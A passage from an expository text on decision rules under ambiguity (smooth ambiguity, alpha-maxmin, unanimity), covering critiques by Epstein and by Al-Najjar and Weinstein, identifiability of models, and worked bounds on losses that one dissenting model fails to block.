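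Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein chose the wrong models. The person has information about the construction urn, and a list of three color urns has no place for it. They give the construction urn six balls, two of them labeled r, and let each model be one possible set of labels:

| Labels in the construction urn | Chance of label b | Chance of a blue ball |
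|---|---|---|
| 2 r, 4 b, 0 g | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| 2 r, 3 b, 1 g | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| 2 r, 2 b, 2 g | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 r, 1 b, 3 g | 1/6 | 2/9 |
| 2 r, 0 b, 4 g | 0 | 1/9 |

A bet on red or on r wins with probability 1/3 in every row. With equal weights and λ = 4, either bet is worth 0.33, a bet on blue is worth 0.29, and a bet on b is worth 0.23. Ellsberg's pattern now appears for both urns and is stronger for the labels, as Epstein said it should be. If the person learns that there is at least one b and one g, the top and bottom rows drop out and the value of the bet on blue rises to 0.32, with φ unchanged. If the person learns that there are two of each label, only one model remains and the penalty disappears.

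The reply rebuts the charge of inconsistency, because one agent with a fixed λ makes all the choices Epstein found intuitive and stops being cautious once it knows the odds.

Epstein had anticipated a move like this, objecting that if the construction urn existed only in the person's head, an analyst could always add states until the axiom about bets on models became impossible to refute. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the states should include all the information the person has, which an analyst can determine before seeing any choices. That works in a laboratory with real urns but helps less where nobody has written the information down.

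Whether a λ measured with urns applies elsewhere is partly an empirical question. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (Ozbek, 2026) cites an experiment by Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido that rejects the hypothesis that ambiguity aversion stays constant as people become better off.

The reply also has a drawback, which is that a bet's value can depend on which models the agent lists. In the six-ball urn, the bet on blue is worth 0.20 with three models and 0.29 with five, although its overall chance is 1/3 in both cases. An agent that averages would not need to decide which list is right, because it would value the bet the same under either.

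### Tossing a coin between two urns

Epstein's other thought experiment involves two urns, filled by different people who had no contact, each with red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A person is offered three bets, which are red from urn 1, red from urn 2, and a fair coin toss between those two bets. Epstein thinks an ambiguity-averse person could well be indifferent among all three, since the ambiguity in one urn doesn't offset the ambiguity in the other. A coin toss between red and blue in urn 1 wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so the same person should prefer it to a coin toss between blue in urn 1 and red in urn 2. Epstein proves that no smooth agent with concave φ can have both attitudes at all stakes, though a maxmin agent can.

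Klibanoff and colleagues reject the indifference. Tossing a coin to choose between the urns halves the exposure to each, much like spreading money over independent assets. Suppose each urn's share of red is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, independently of the other's. At λ = 4, a bet on red from either urn is worth 0.39, but the coin toss between the two bets is worth 0.44, because there is a 50% chance that the shares differ and average 1/2. Maxmin values all three bets at 0.25 because it uses only the case where both urns have the lower share. Any rule based only on the best and worst models also leaves out the benefit of diversification.

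Here the smooth rule gives the more sensible answer, at least for someone who accepts that ambiguity is worth avoiding. Epstein objects that the same preference for spreading would appear if the weights were known odds, so it would again reflect a failure of reduction. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that known odds belong inside a single model, which leaves no disagreement between models to spread. They also cite an experiment that found evidence that ambiguity-averse people prefer the coin toss. The dispute is therefore about what people want from the coin toss, and the thought experiment doesn't show a contradiction in the rule.

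### Paying not to know

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object more broadly to every rule that produces Ellsberg's pattern by relaxing the sure-thing principle. They accept Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, which is that people should not regret a choice after someone explains it to them. Ellsberg's subjects often pass this test for the choices themselves, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein would also show them what those choices lead to when information arrives halfway through. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of the essay, gives examples.

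For example, suppose a ball is drawn from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent bets on red or black, and wins if the ball is that color or yellow. Beforehand, a maxmin agent's best plan is to bet on black, because "black or yellow" has a known chance of 2/3, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3. Now suppose the agent can learn whether the ball is yellow before it bets. If the ball isn't yellow, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so a maxmin agent that updates every model switches to red. Its overall plan then wins on "red or yellow", which it ranked lower beforehand, so if it foresees the switch, it prefers not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

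The smooth agent has the same problem. If it starts with equal weights on "no black balls" and "no yellow balls", news that the ball isn't yellow changes them to 1/4 and 3/4, because the news is three times as likely under "no yellow balls". Red and black then have equal average chances of 1/2, but at λ = 4 the agent values red at 0.40 and black at 0.30, so it bets on red. Before the news, it values "red or yellow" at 0.49 and "black or yellow" at 0.67. It would therefore give up as much as 0.18 units of utility to avoid free information, while an averager would give up none.

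Marciano Siniscalchi lets the agent foresee its later choices and plan around them. Refusing information is then a form of commitment, as when a smoker throws away cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a smoker can't reason away a craving, but an agent that dislikes the results of its decision rule can change the rule.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead change how the agent updates, so that it keeps to its original plan. In this example, a maxmin agent can discard the models that gave black a chance below 1/6. The worst case for black is then 1/3, the same as for red, so the agent can bet on black as planned.

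Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. In their example, an agent can pay S at the start to make yellow pay 10 instead of 0. A maxmin agent pays if S is below 10/3 and plans to bet on black. If S is higher, it doesn't pay and plans to bet on red. Once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, the payment is irrelevant to whether red or black is the better bet. But an agent that keeps to its plan still bets on black if it paid and on red if it didn't, so a sunk cost determines its choice.

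Under either answer, the agent gives up something that an averager keeps. The objection therefore holds for choices made in stages, where plans can become inconsistent over time. It doesn't apply to an agent that chooses once or can commit to a plan before any news arrives. It also doesn't show where good weights come from. Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the Bayesian method leaves open what makes beliefs reasonable and how agents should form them.

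### What counts as one model

The two values of the bet on blue are an instance of a general problem. Take an action worth −1 under one model and +1 under another, with equal weights. At λ = 1 its smooth value is

−ln( ½ · e + ½ · e⁻¹ ) ≈ −0.43

If the agent replaces the two models with their average, the action is worth 0 under that single model, so its smooth value is also 0. If the action's value rises by 0.2 under both models, the agent with two models values it at −0.23 and keeps the default, while the agent with one model values it at 0.2 and acts. The agents choose differently even though they have the same λ and assign the same overall probability to every event.

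When φ is concave, merging models never lowers an action's smooth value, and splitting them never raises it. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) bases a strong form of ambiguity aversion on the same kind of comparison, between sets of weighted models with the same average but different spreads. Merging and splitting don't affect model averaging, which depends only on the average. They can also affect maxmin and unanimity, since merging the models worth −1 and +1 removes the veto.

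Merging models does little harm if they nearly agree. For small λ the penalty is proportional to the variance across models, and merging removes only the variance within each merged group. With John's five heart-disease calculators, merging the three low estimates (25, 25 and 27 percent) and the two high ones (50 and 53) keeps 99 percent of the variance. Pairing 25 with 53 and 27 with 50, and leaving the other 25 alone, keeps only 19 percent. A designer who groups models by similarity for the decision at hand will lose little, but models that are similar for one decision may differ for the next.

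### Models that data could tell apart

Denti and Pomatto offer a principled answer to what a model is. They require the set of models to be *identifiable*, which means that data could in principle reveal the correct one. Formally, there must be a function k that assigns a model to each state of the world, such that

p_i( {s : k(s) = i} ) = 1 for every model i

If model i is correct, the state almost surely identifies i. Suppose two models of a coin give chances of heads of 1/4 and 3/4. A state that records only one toss can't identify the correct model, because heads can occur under both, but a state that records an endless series of tosses almost surely can, through the long-run frequency of heads. For an urn, the state can include the contents, which someone could check by opening the urn.

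Ozbek sets out what this means when there are finitely many states. The models divide the states into groups that don't overlap. Each group's total probability is the weight of its model, and the model consists of the probabilities within the group, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose an agent bets on a draw from urn A or urn B without knowing which:

| State | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| Urn A, bet wins | 1/8 |
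| Urn A, bet loses | 3/8 |
| Urn B, bet wins | 3/8 |
| Urn B, bet loses | 1/8 |

Grouping the states by urn gives two equally weighted models under which the bet is worth 0.25 and 0.75. At λ = 4 its smooth value is 0.39. The value rises to 0.50 if all four states form one group and falls to 0.17 if each state is its own group. In the latter case, the bet's outcome is certain under every model. All three groupings are identifiable, so identifiability alone doesn't determine which one to use.

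Denti and Pomatto infer the grouping from the agent's own choices by looking for events that satisfy the sure-thing principle. An event satisfies it if the agent's ranking of actions that differ only within the event does not depend on the outcomes they share outside it, and the same holds for the event's complement. An agent that groups the states by urn obeys the principle for "urn A" but can violate it for "bet wins". Denti and Pomatto prove that, unless φ is a straight line, these events are exactly the ones that settle which model is correct, apart from events of probability zero. Their main axiom requires that if the agent prefers one action to another given every such event, mixing both with any third action must preserve that preference.

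An observer can recover the model weights and φ from these choices, with φ fixed up to a choice of units. This answers much of Epstein's worry that the rule has no clear behavioral content. The agent still follows Savage's axioms when it bets on which model is correct, but its own choices determine which bets count as bets on models. The theorem assumes infinitely many models, none with positive weight, so it doesn't cover a list of ten. Ozbek's version allows finite lists of at least three models, under further conditions.

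The result identifies which models an agent uses, but not which it should use. Denti and Pomatto give the example of a new virus. Epidemiologists disagree about which factors matter, so adopting one statistical model is a judgment call. They add that a policymaker facing climate change may not know which facts would resolve the ambiguity, and that maxmin may then require less.

A designer could rule out the four-group version of the urn bet by separating models only if some evidence other than the bet's outcome would distinguish them. That rule still allows either one group or two, so the designer has to set λ for a particular list of models and revise it if the list changes. In the urn bet, for example, λ = 4 with two models gives about the same value as λ = 0.9 with four.

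## The alpha-maxmin rule: mixing the worst and the best case

The smooth rule needs a weight for every model, and an action's value can change when the agent splits or merges models. The alpha-maxmin rule uses no weights. It needs only a model set and a number α between 0 and 1, and it values an action at

α · min_i V_i(a) + (1 − α) · max_i V_i(a)

The weight on the worst case is α. At α = 1 the rule is maxmin, and at α = 0 it ranks actions by their best case alone. At α = 3/4, the bet worth 0.25 under one model and 0.75 under another has a value of 0.375, so the agent would take it over a sure 0.3 but not over a sure 0.4.

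### From Hurwicz's criterion to sets of models

Hurwicz proposed this kind of mixture in February 1951, in a discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts, Hurwicz's paper was about situations where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. His criterion therefore mixes the best and worst utility an action could yield in any state of the world, without using expected utilities.

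In that form, the criterion doesn't explain the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn. All four bets pay either $100 or nothing, so they have the same best and worst cases, and Ellsberg pointed out that anyone using the criterion would be indifferent among them. He thought such criteria suited complete ignorance, whereas his subjects knew that a third of the balls were red, which rules out many distributions.

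Alpha-maxmin takes the best and worst cases over the distributions that remain. The chance of black is between 0 and 2/3, so a bet on black is worth (1 − α) · 2/3, compared with 1/3 for a bet on red. A bet on red or yellow is worth 1 − (2/3)α, compared with 2/3 for a bet on black or yellow. If α is above 1/2, the agent prefers the known odds in both choices, which is the common pattern. If α is below 1/2, the agent prefers the unknown odds in both, as a minority of Ellsberg's subjects did. Maxmin can't produce the second pattern. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) cites later experiments in which people tended to seek ambiguity, so a rule that allows for both attitudes is useful for describing behavior.

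### Why the models in between don't count

Hurwicz's main interest was in the whole class of rules that look only at the extremes, and he showed that some mild-looking conditions lead to it. He later simplified the argument with Kenneth Arrow, in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1977). The 2020 account reduces it to four conditions. They concern states of the world, but they can be restated for models:

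- The agent's ranking of actions is transitive.
- Raising an action's value under some models never makes the action worse, and raising it under all of them makes it better.
- It doesn't matter which model gives which value.
- If two models agree about both of the actions under comparison, merging those models doesn't change the ranking.

With three models, we can write an action as a list of three values, one for each model. The actions (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) each have the same value under the first two models. Merging those models turns the actions into (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are equally good because it doesn't matter which model gives which value. So (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) are equally good. Reordering the values of (1, 1, 0) gives (0, 1, 1), which is therefore as good as (0, 0, 1). Any action (0, x, 1) with x between 0 and 1 is at least as good as (0, 0, 1) and no better than (0, 1,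 1), so its middle value makes no difference.

The third condition excludes model weights, while the fourth makes the ranking independent of how many near-copies of a model the agent lists. An agent that satisfies both must ignore everything between the extremes. This is a serious drawback, because the agent is then indifferent between (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), although the first is better under one model and no worse under the others. If the agent must also strictly prefer an action with this kind of advantage, the conditions contradict each other. According to the 2020 account, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson presents the argument as an impossibility result. The account's author came to think that looking only at the extremes is too restrictive.

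The alpha-maxmin rule can rank two actions equally even when one is better under most models. Suppose there are ten models. Action A is worth −1 under model 1 and 5 under the other nine. Action B is worth 5 under model 2 and −1 under the other nine. A is worth 6 more than B under eight models and the same under the remaining two, but the rule ranks them equally for any alpha because both have a worst value of −1 and a best value of 5.

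| Rule | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal weights | 4.40 | −0.40 |
| Smooth, equal weights, λ = 0.1 | 4.21 | −0.54 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 3/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Maxmin | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Alpha-maxmin ranks A and B equally at every α. A tie-breaking rule wouldn't help much. If B gained 0.1 under every model, the agent would strictly prefer B, even though eight models would still favor A by 5.9.

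Action B also shows that one optimistic model can get an action approved. Without model 2, B is worth −1 under every model, and the agent rejects it at any α. Adding model 2 raises B's value to 0.50 at α = 3/4, and the agent chooses B over the default. This can't happen under unanimity, where an extra model can only block actions. With α below 1, the agent has to be as careful about admitting very optimistic models as very pessimistic ones.

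One remedy is to use a different set of models for the best case. If this set contains only one trusted model, the rule mixes the worst case with the expected utility under that model. If the trusted model is the equal-weight average of the ten models and α = 3/4, A is worth 0.35 and B is worth −0.85, so the agent takes A and rejects B. Economists have studied this variant widely as *ε-contamination*. It prevents a single optimistic model from determining the best case, but the agent again needs a distribution that it trusts, a need that alpha-maxmin was meant to avoid.

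### Completing an incomplete ranking

Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020) give the rule a clearer purpose in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, where MEU stands for maxmin expected utility. As in the work of Gilboa and colleagues, their agent has two rankings based on the same models and utilities. The first follows Bewley's unanimity rule and contains the comparisons that the agent finds uncontroversial. The second applies when the agent has to choose, and uses alpha-maxmin, rather than maxmin, to fill in the comparisons that unanimity leaves open.

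The main condition linking the two rankings is *security-potential dominance*. It compares each action with sure things:

- Action f is *more secure* than g if f is uncontroversially at least as good as every sure thing that g is uncontroversially at least as good as.
- Action f has *more potential* than g if no sure thing is uncontroversially at least as good as f unless it is also uncontroversially at least as good as g.

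Across the models, f is more secure than g if its worst case is at least as good as g's, and it has more potential if its best case is at least as good as g's. If both hold, the agent must rank f at least as high as g when it has to choose.

The formula follows from this condition and one further assumption, which is that mixing two actions with the same sure thing never changes their ranking. This implies that adding a constant to all of an action's values adds the same constant to its overall value, and that rescaling works in the same way. Take an action with worst case m and best case M. Subtract M from all its values and divide by M − m, so that its worst case becomes −1 and its best case 0. By security-potential dominance, all actions with these two extremes are equally good. Call their common value −α. It lies between −1 and 0, because such an action is at least as good as a sure −1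 and no better than a sure 0. Reversing the two steps gives the original action the value

M − α · (M − m) = α · m + (1 − α) · M

Gilboa and colleagues instead link the two rankings with Caution, the condition that favors a sure thing unless every model rates the action at least as high. If the models' ratings of an action range from −1 to 0, at least one model rates it below a sure −0.9, so a cautious agent takes the sure −0.9. The same holds for any sure value above −1, so the action can't be worth more than −1. Under Caution, α must therefore be 1, and the rule becomes maxmin.

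The difference shows when the agent chooses between the bet worth 0.25 or 0.75 and a sure 0.3. Caution requires the sure 0.3, since the bet is worse under one model. Security-potential dominance allows either choice, because the sure 0.3 is more secure but the bet has more potential. An agent with α = 3/4 takes the bet, while one with α = 0.95 values it at 0.275 and takes the sure 0.3. The account doesn't determine which of these values of α is right.

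Security-potential dominance is a stronger assumption than it may seem. After B gains 0.1 under every model, it has both more security and more potential than A, so the condition requires the agent to prefer B or be indifferent, even though A does better under eight of the ten models. The condition compares each option only with sure things, which reveals just that option's worst and best cases, and never compares A and B under the same model.

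The account also assumes that the agent has to choose. An agent with a safe default can instead follow Bewley's inertia and keep the default when the models disagree. Alpha-maxmin is easier to defend when there is no default, as when a doctor must pick one of two new treatments, or when always keeping the default would mean giving up too much.

### A cautious self and a hopeful self

Chateauneuf, Faro and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha-maxmin as an aggregation of two selves*, derive the same formula by modeling the agent as two selves, each with its own preferences. A pessimistic self judges an action by its worst case, and an optimistic self judges it by its best case. Alpha-maxmin is a weighted combination of the two, with α as the pessimistic self's weight.

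Even if the selves have no agreed shares, they can rank one action above another when both prefer it. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) studies this incomplete ranking and finds that it is generally less conservative than Bewley's. If an action is better than another under every model, its worst and best cases are both at least as good, so both selves favor it too. The reverse doesn't hold, since both selves prefer the improved B to A but unanimity ranks neither above the other. Agreement between the selves is therefore much weaker evidence for an action than agreement among the models.

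### The same choices from a narrower set

It is natural to read α as the agent's caution and the model set as its uncertainty. But different combinations of the two can lead to exactly the same choices. Suppose an event has a probability somewhere between 1/6 and 5/6, and a bet on it pays 1 unit of utility if it happens and nothing otherwise. At α = 3/4 the bet is worth

3/4 · 1/6 + 1/4 · 5/6 = 1/3

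A maxmin agent that puts the probability between 1/3 and 2/3 also values the bet at 1/3, and both agents value a bet against the event at 1/3.

The two agents agree on every action that depends only on this event. Let L be an action's value if the event has probability 1/6, and H its value if the probability is 5/6. Since 1/3 = (3/4)(1/6) + (1/4)(5/6), the action is worth (3/4)L + (1/4)H if the probability is 1/3. Similarly, it is worth (1/4)L + (3/4)H if the probability is 2/3. The smaller of these two values weights the lower of L and H by 3/4, as alpha-maxmin does with the wider range.

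The apparently softer rule therefore still rejects an action that fails under a single model, but only if that model belongs to a narrower set. Failing under a model that gives the event a probability of 1/3 or 2/3 is enough for rejection, while failing only under models outside that range is not.

Several other combinations give the same choices:

| α | Range of probabilities | Value of a bet on the event |
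|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 5/6 | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 1/6 to 5/6 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 |

In each row, the width of the range multiplied by 2α − 1 is 1/3. This is because the values of a bet on the event and a bet against it add up to 1 − (2α − 1) · width, so the agent's prices for the two bets reveal only this product. The agents in the first and last rows make the same choices, even though the first seems well informed and extremely cautious, while the last seems to know nothing about the event and to be only moderately cautious.

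If α falls while the range stays at 1/6 to 5/6, the set of probabilities with a veto shrinks towards its center. At α = 1/2 only the probability 1/2 is left, and the agent behaves exactly like one that averages the two ends of the range with equal weight. So when a single probability is uncertain, lowering α from 1 to 1/2 takes the agent from giving every probability in the range a veto to model averaging.

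### When the equivalence holds

Frick and colleagues work out exactly when two agents with different values of α make the same choices. Let the wider set be P, used with α₁, and the narrower set be Q, used with α₂, where both numbers are above 1/2 and α₁ is the smaller. Both sets include every blend of their members, which doesn't affect any worst or best case. If the utilities are the same and neither set is a single model, the choices coincide exactly when P is the *γ-expansion* of Q:

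P = { γq + (1 − γ)q′ : q and q′ in Q }, with γ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1) / (2α₁ − 1)

Since γ is greater than 1, this formula starts at one model in Q and moves directly away from another. For α₁ = 3/4 and α₂ = 1, γ is 3/2. Starting at 1/3 and moving away from 2/3 gives 3/2 · 1/3 − 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/6, and the opposite move gives 5/6. A mirror-image condition applies when α₁ and α₂ are both below 1/2. We can therefore always tell from an agent's choices whether α is above or below 1/2, but often we can't learn anything more about its value.

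When α is above 1/2, the alpha-maxmin rule is equivalent to a strict veto over a narrower set of models in at least two cases. The first is when the agent has only two models and their blends. The second is when the set is symmetric around a central model, and the narrower set is then the original set shrunk towards the center by the factor 2α − 1.

With three models, there may be no narrower set for which maxmin reproduces the α-maxmin agent's choices. Suppose each model assigns probability 1 to a different outcome. Action X is worth 1 under model 1 and 0 under the others, while action Y is worth 1 under model 2 and 0 under the others. At α = 3/4, each action is worth 1/4. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected utility of 1/2 under models 1 and 2 and 0 under model 3, so the coin toss is worth only 1/8. The agent therefore prefers either action to the coin toss. A maxmin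 agent, whichever models it uses, never ranks a mixture of two equally good actions below both of them.

This example also shows that α above 1/2 doesn't guarantee a dislike of ambiguity in Gilboa and Schmeidler's sense. Tossing the coin lowers the best case from 1 to 1/2 and leaves the worst case at 0, so the rule penalizes hedging. This case is probably the more relevant one for an ensemble of many different models. Lowering α to make maxmin less cautious may shrink the veto group, or it may produce an agent that sometimes prefers to gamble on one model being right.

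### What choices reveal about α

Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, explains why a range of values of α can fit the same behavior. The argument uses pairs of actions that hedge each other perfectly, such as a bet on an event and a bet against it. Let b be the agent's value for the first bet and b′ its value for the second. If an observer assumes some α other than 1/2, the lowest probability in the agent's set must be

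[ α · b − (1 − α) · (1 − b′) ] / (2α − 1)

With b = b′ = 1/3, this gives 1/3 for α = 1, 1/6 for α = 3/4, and 0 for α = 2/3. For α = 0.6 it gives −1/3, which isn't a probability, so 0.6 can't be the agent's α.

Hartmann turns this calculation into two axioms. Both replace each action with a sure thing the agent finds equally good, and then combine the sure things for an action and its perfect hedge, with weights α and 1 − α. They compare these combinations for pairs that hedge to the same constant utility. For α above 1/2, they require the following:

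- *α-monotonicity*: if f is at least as good as g in every state, the combination for f and its hedge is at least as good as the combination for g and its hedge.
- *α-ambiguity attitude*: if the combination for f is at least as good as the one for g, mixing f into g, and the hedge of f into the hedge of g, never makes the combination for g worse.

At α = 1 the hedges have no weight, and the axioms reduce to ordinary dominance and to Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion. Hartmann proves that, along with standard conditions, they characterize alpha-maxmin for any fixed α except 1/2. (For α below 1/2, the comparisons are reversed.)

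As α falls from 1 towards 1/2, α-monotonicity becomes harder to satisfy and α-ambiguity attitude becomes easier to satisfy. The values of α that fit an agent's choices therefore form a closed interval, which may be a single point. At the end of the interval nearest 1/2, the model set is as large as it can be and contains a model that gives some event probability 0. In one of Hartmann's examples, the models surround a central distribution that gives three states probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. The same choices fit α = 1 with a radius of 1/16, α = 3/4 with a radius of 1/8, and α = 5/8 with a radius of 1/4. A larger radius would require negative probabilities.

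This advances our understanding of the rule, but the axioms include α, so anyone testing whether a person follows alpha-maxmin has to propose a value first. The axioms also fail to characterize the rule at α = 1/2. In Hartmann's counterexample, an agent that judges each action by the second-best of its three possible outcomes satisfies the axioms for α = 1/2 but doesn't follow alpha-maxmin.

### The finite-state collapse

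Ghirardato and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by inferring the model set from the agent's choices before estimating α. In their definition, an agent *unambiguously prefers* f to g if it still prefers f after both are mixed, in any proportion, with any third action. If some mixture reverses the preference, the third action must have hedged some of the ambiguity or added to it. They prove that this relation can be represented by a set of models, with f unambiguously preferred to g when f is at least as good under every model in the set. They then derive alpha-maxmin from a further axiom, which requires the agent to be indifferent between two actions whose expected utilities cover the same range across the inferred models.

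Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011), in *The α-MEU model*, showed that when the number of states is finite, an alpha-maxmin agent satisfies the axioms only if α is 0 or 1, or if the agent always follows a single model, in which case α has no effect on its choices. They also gave an example with infinitely many states, the numbers from 0 to 1, in which the axioms can hold.

For the event with a probability between 1/6 and 5/6, an agent with α = 3/4 chooses exactly like a maxmin agent with the range 1/3 to 2/3. The mixing test uses only choices, so it returns the narrower range, and with that range α has to be 1. The test therefore counts part of the agent's attitude as part of the agent's information. *Differentiating Ambiguity*, an earlier comment by Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, makes a related criticism by showing that for preferences of Hurwicz's type, the inferred ambiguity depends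 on parameters that intuitively describe attitude.

When no maxmin agent makes the same choices as the alpha-maxmin agent, the method fails in another way. An example is the three models that are each certain of a different outcome, again with α = 3/4. The inferred set contains only blends of these models, and its extreme members put 3/4 of the weight on one model and 1/4 on another. If an action is worth 0, x and 1 under the three original models, with x between 0 and 1, its worst value in the inferred set is x/4 and its best is 3/4 + x/4. Any weighted average of the two rises with x. But the agent values the action at 1/4 whatever x is, so no value of α, applied to the inferred set, gives the agent's valuations.

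Frick and colleagues avoid the collapse by taking the model set from the ranking of uncontroversial comparisons. Suppose two agents, one with the range 1/3 to 2/3 and the other with the range 1/6 to 5/6, can each choose between the bet on the event and a sure 0.25. Both choose the bet, and mixing both options with a third action never changes that choice. But the bet is uncontroversially better only for the agent with the narrower range, because some of the other agent's models value it below 0.25. The ranking of choices and the ranking of uncontroversial comparisons together determine a unique model set, and also a unique α unless the set contains only one model.

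An observer therefore needs evidence beyond the agent's forced choices. Frick and colleagues suggest that an experimenter could charge people a small fee for the option to revise a choice later, assuming nobody pays to revise a choice they find uncontroversial. Comparisons between bets with two possible payoffs would be enough to identify α, and then the model set, provided α isn't 1/2.

If a designer writes down the model set for an artificial or institutional agent, the set is known from the start, so the designer can use the rule despite the non-uniqueness and the collapse. Both still affect what a chosen α means. Suppose an event has a probability between 1/6 and 5/6. With α = 3/4, an expected loss under a model outside the middle half of that range (1/3 to 2/3) is no longer enough to reject an action. For example, an action that gains 1 if the event happens and loses 0.4 if it doesn't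 is worth 0.07, so the agent accepts it, even though its expected loss is 0.17 if the true probability is 1/6. The choice of set can also matter later, because agents with different sets may make the same choices at first but different ones after updating on evidence.

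## How much harm one dissenting model can fail to stop

Under the unanimity rule, the agent never accepts an action that has a negative value under any model in the set. The smooth rule and alpha-maxmin both accept some actions with a negative value under at least one model, so it matters how far below 0 that value can go. The limits below are calculated directly from each rule's formula, not taken from a published theorem. Unless stated otherwise, they use the ten equally weighted models from before, with λ = 1 for the smooth rule and α = 0.75 for alpha-maxmin.

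### Unanimous approval is still enough

Suppose every model values an action at least as highly as the default. Under smooth ambiguity, φ is increasing, so the action's φ-value is at least as high as the default's under every model, and its weighted mean is therefore at least as high. Under alpha-maxmin, the action's worst and best values are each at least as high as the default's. Both rules therefore rank the action at least as high as the default, whatever λ, α or the weights are. Gilboa and colleagues call this requirement *Consistency*. Frick and colleagues don't need to assume it separately, because it follows from security-potential dominance.

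The converse no longer holds. An action worth 1 under nine models and −0.01 under the tenth has a smooth value of 0.84 and an alpha-maxmin value of 0.24. Both rules accept it, but unanimity rejects it.

Some formulas that penalize disagreement reject actions that unanimity would accept. For example, some designers replace the smooth rule with its small-λ approximation, the average minus λ/2 times the variance. If an action is worth 100 under nine models and 1 under the tenth, every model favors it over a default worth 0, and its exact smooth value is 3.30. But the variance formula gives −351, so an agent using that formula would keep the default.

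Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out the same defect in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model trains on scores from a learned reward model. In their plotted example, eight of ten reward models give a response a high score and two give it a low one. As caution rises, the value from the variance formula falls below the lowest of the ten scores, and no reweighting of the ten could produce a value that low.

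### The largest loss each rule accepts

Suppose an action is worth −L under model i, which has weight μ_i, and at most B under every other model. The agent can accept the largest L when the action is worth exactly B under all the other models.

An averager accepts if (1 − μ_i) · B − μ_i · L is at least 0, which means

L ≤ B · (1 − μ_i) / μ_i

An alpha-maxmin agent accepts if (1 − α) · B − α · L is at least 0, so

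L ≤ B · (1 − α) / α

With exponential φ, the default has a score of −1. The agent accepts if the action's score is at least as high, which requires

μ_i · exp(λL) + (1 − μ_i) · exp(−λB) ≤ 1

Solving for L gives

L ≤ (1/λ) · ln[ (1 − (1 − μ_i) · exp(−λB)) / μ_i ] < (1/λ) · ln(1/μ_i)

The last expression doesn't contain B, so however large the gain under the other models, the agent never accepts a loss of ln(1/μ_i)/λ or more under model i. The adversary who shifts the weights subject to a penalty gives the same limit, since the penalty for moving all the weight to model i is exactly that amount.

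These limits also apply when the agent chooses among many actions. The default is always available, so the chosen action must have a value of at least 0. With one dissenting model out of ten, the limits on L are:

| Largest gain B | Averaging | Smooth, λ = 1 | Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.75 | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.90 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 2.30 | 3.33 | 0 |
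| 100 | 900 | 2.30 | 33.3 | 0 |

Alpha-maxmin allows a smaller loss than the smooth rule when the gains, B, are below about 6.9, and a larger loss when they are above that. At B = 0.1 the smooth rule's limit is fairly close to the averager's, because the exponential rule is close to averaging at small stakes.

### Large gains and small weights

Under averaging and alpha-maxmin, the limit grows in proportion to B, so if the gains are a hundred times larger, the acceptable loss can be too. This is a serious weakness for an agent that searches through many actions, because the search tends to find actions whose benefits some model greatly overestimates. Neither rule protects against such an error unless the designer caps the gains.

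The smooth limit levels off because the exponential φ score, −exp(−λV), can never exceed 0. At λ = 1, a gain of 10 already scores −0.00005, so a larger gain can add almost nothing. The score has no lower bound, so a large enough loss under one model outweighs any gain under the others.

A concave φ without an upper bound gives weaker protection. With the function z − exp(−z), which Chambers and Echenique studied, the largest harm that one dissenting model in ten can fail to stop is 2.57 when the other nine predict gains of 1, 6.81 when they predict gains of 100, and 11.4 when they predict gains of 10,000. This limit keeps growing with the gains, but far more slowly than the averager's limit.

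Weight matters as well. If several models predict a loss of at least L, the formulas for averaging and the smooth rule still hold with μ_i replaced by the combined weight of those models. For gains of 100, the limits are:

| Combined weight of the dissenting models | Averaging | Smooth, λ = 1 | Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.11 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.69 | 33.3 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 2.30 | 33.3 |
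| 0.01 | 9,900 | 4.61 | 33.3 |
| One in a million | about 100 million | 13.8 | 33.3 |
| One in a billion | about 100 billion | 20.7 | 33.3 |

The alpha-maxmin limit is the same in every row because the rule doesn't use weights. This helps when an agent has wrongly given the true model a tiny weight. But when nine models out of ten predict a loss, alpha-maxmin allows three times as much harm as averaging. It would accept an action that loses 33 under nine models if the tenth predicts a gain of 100.

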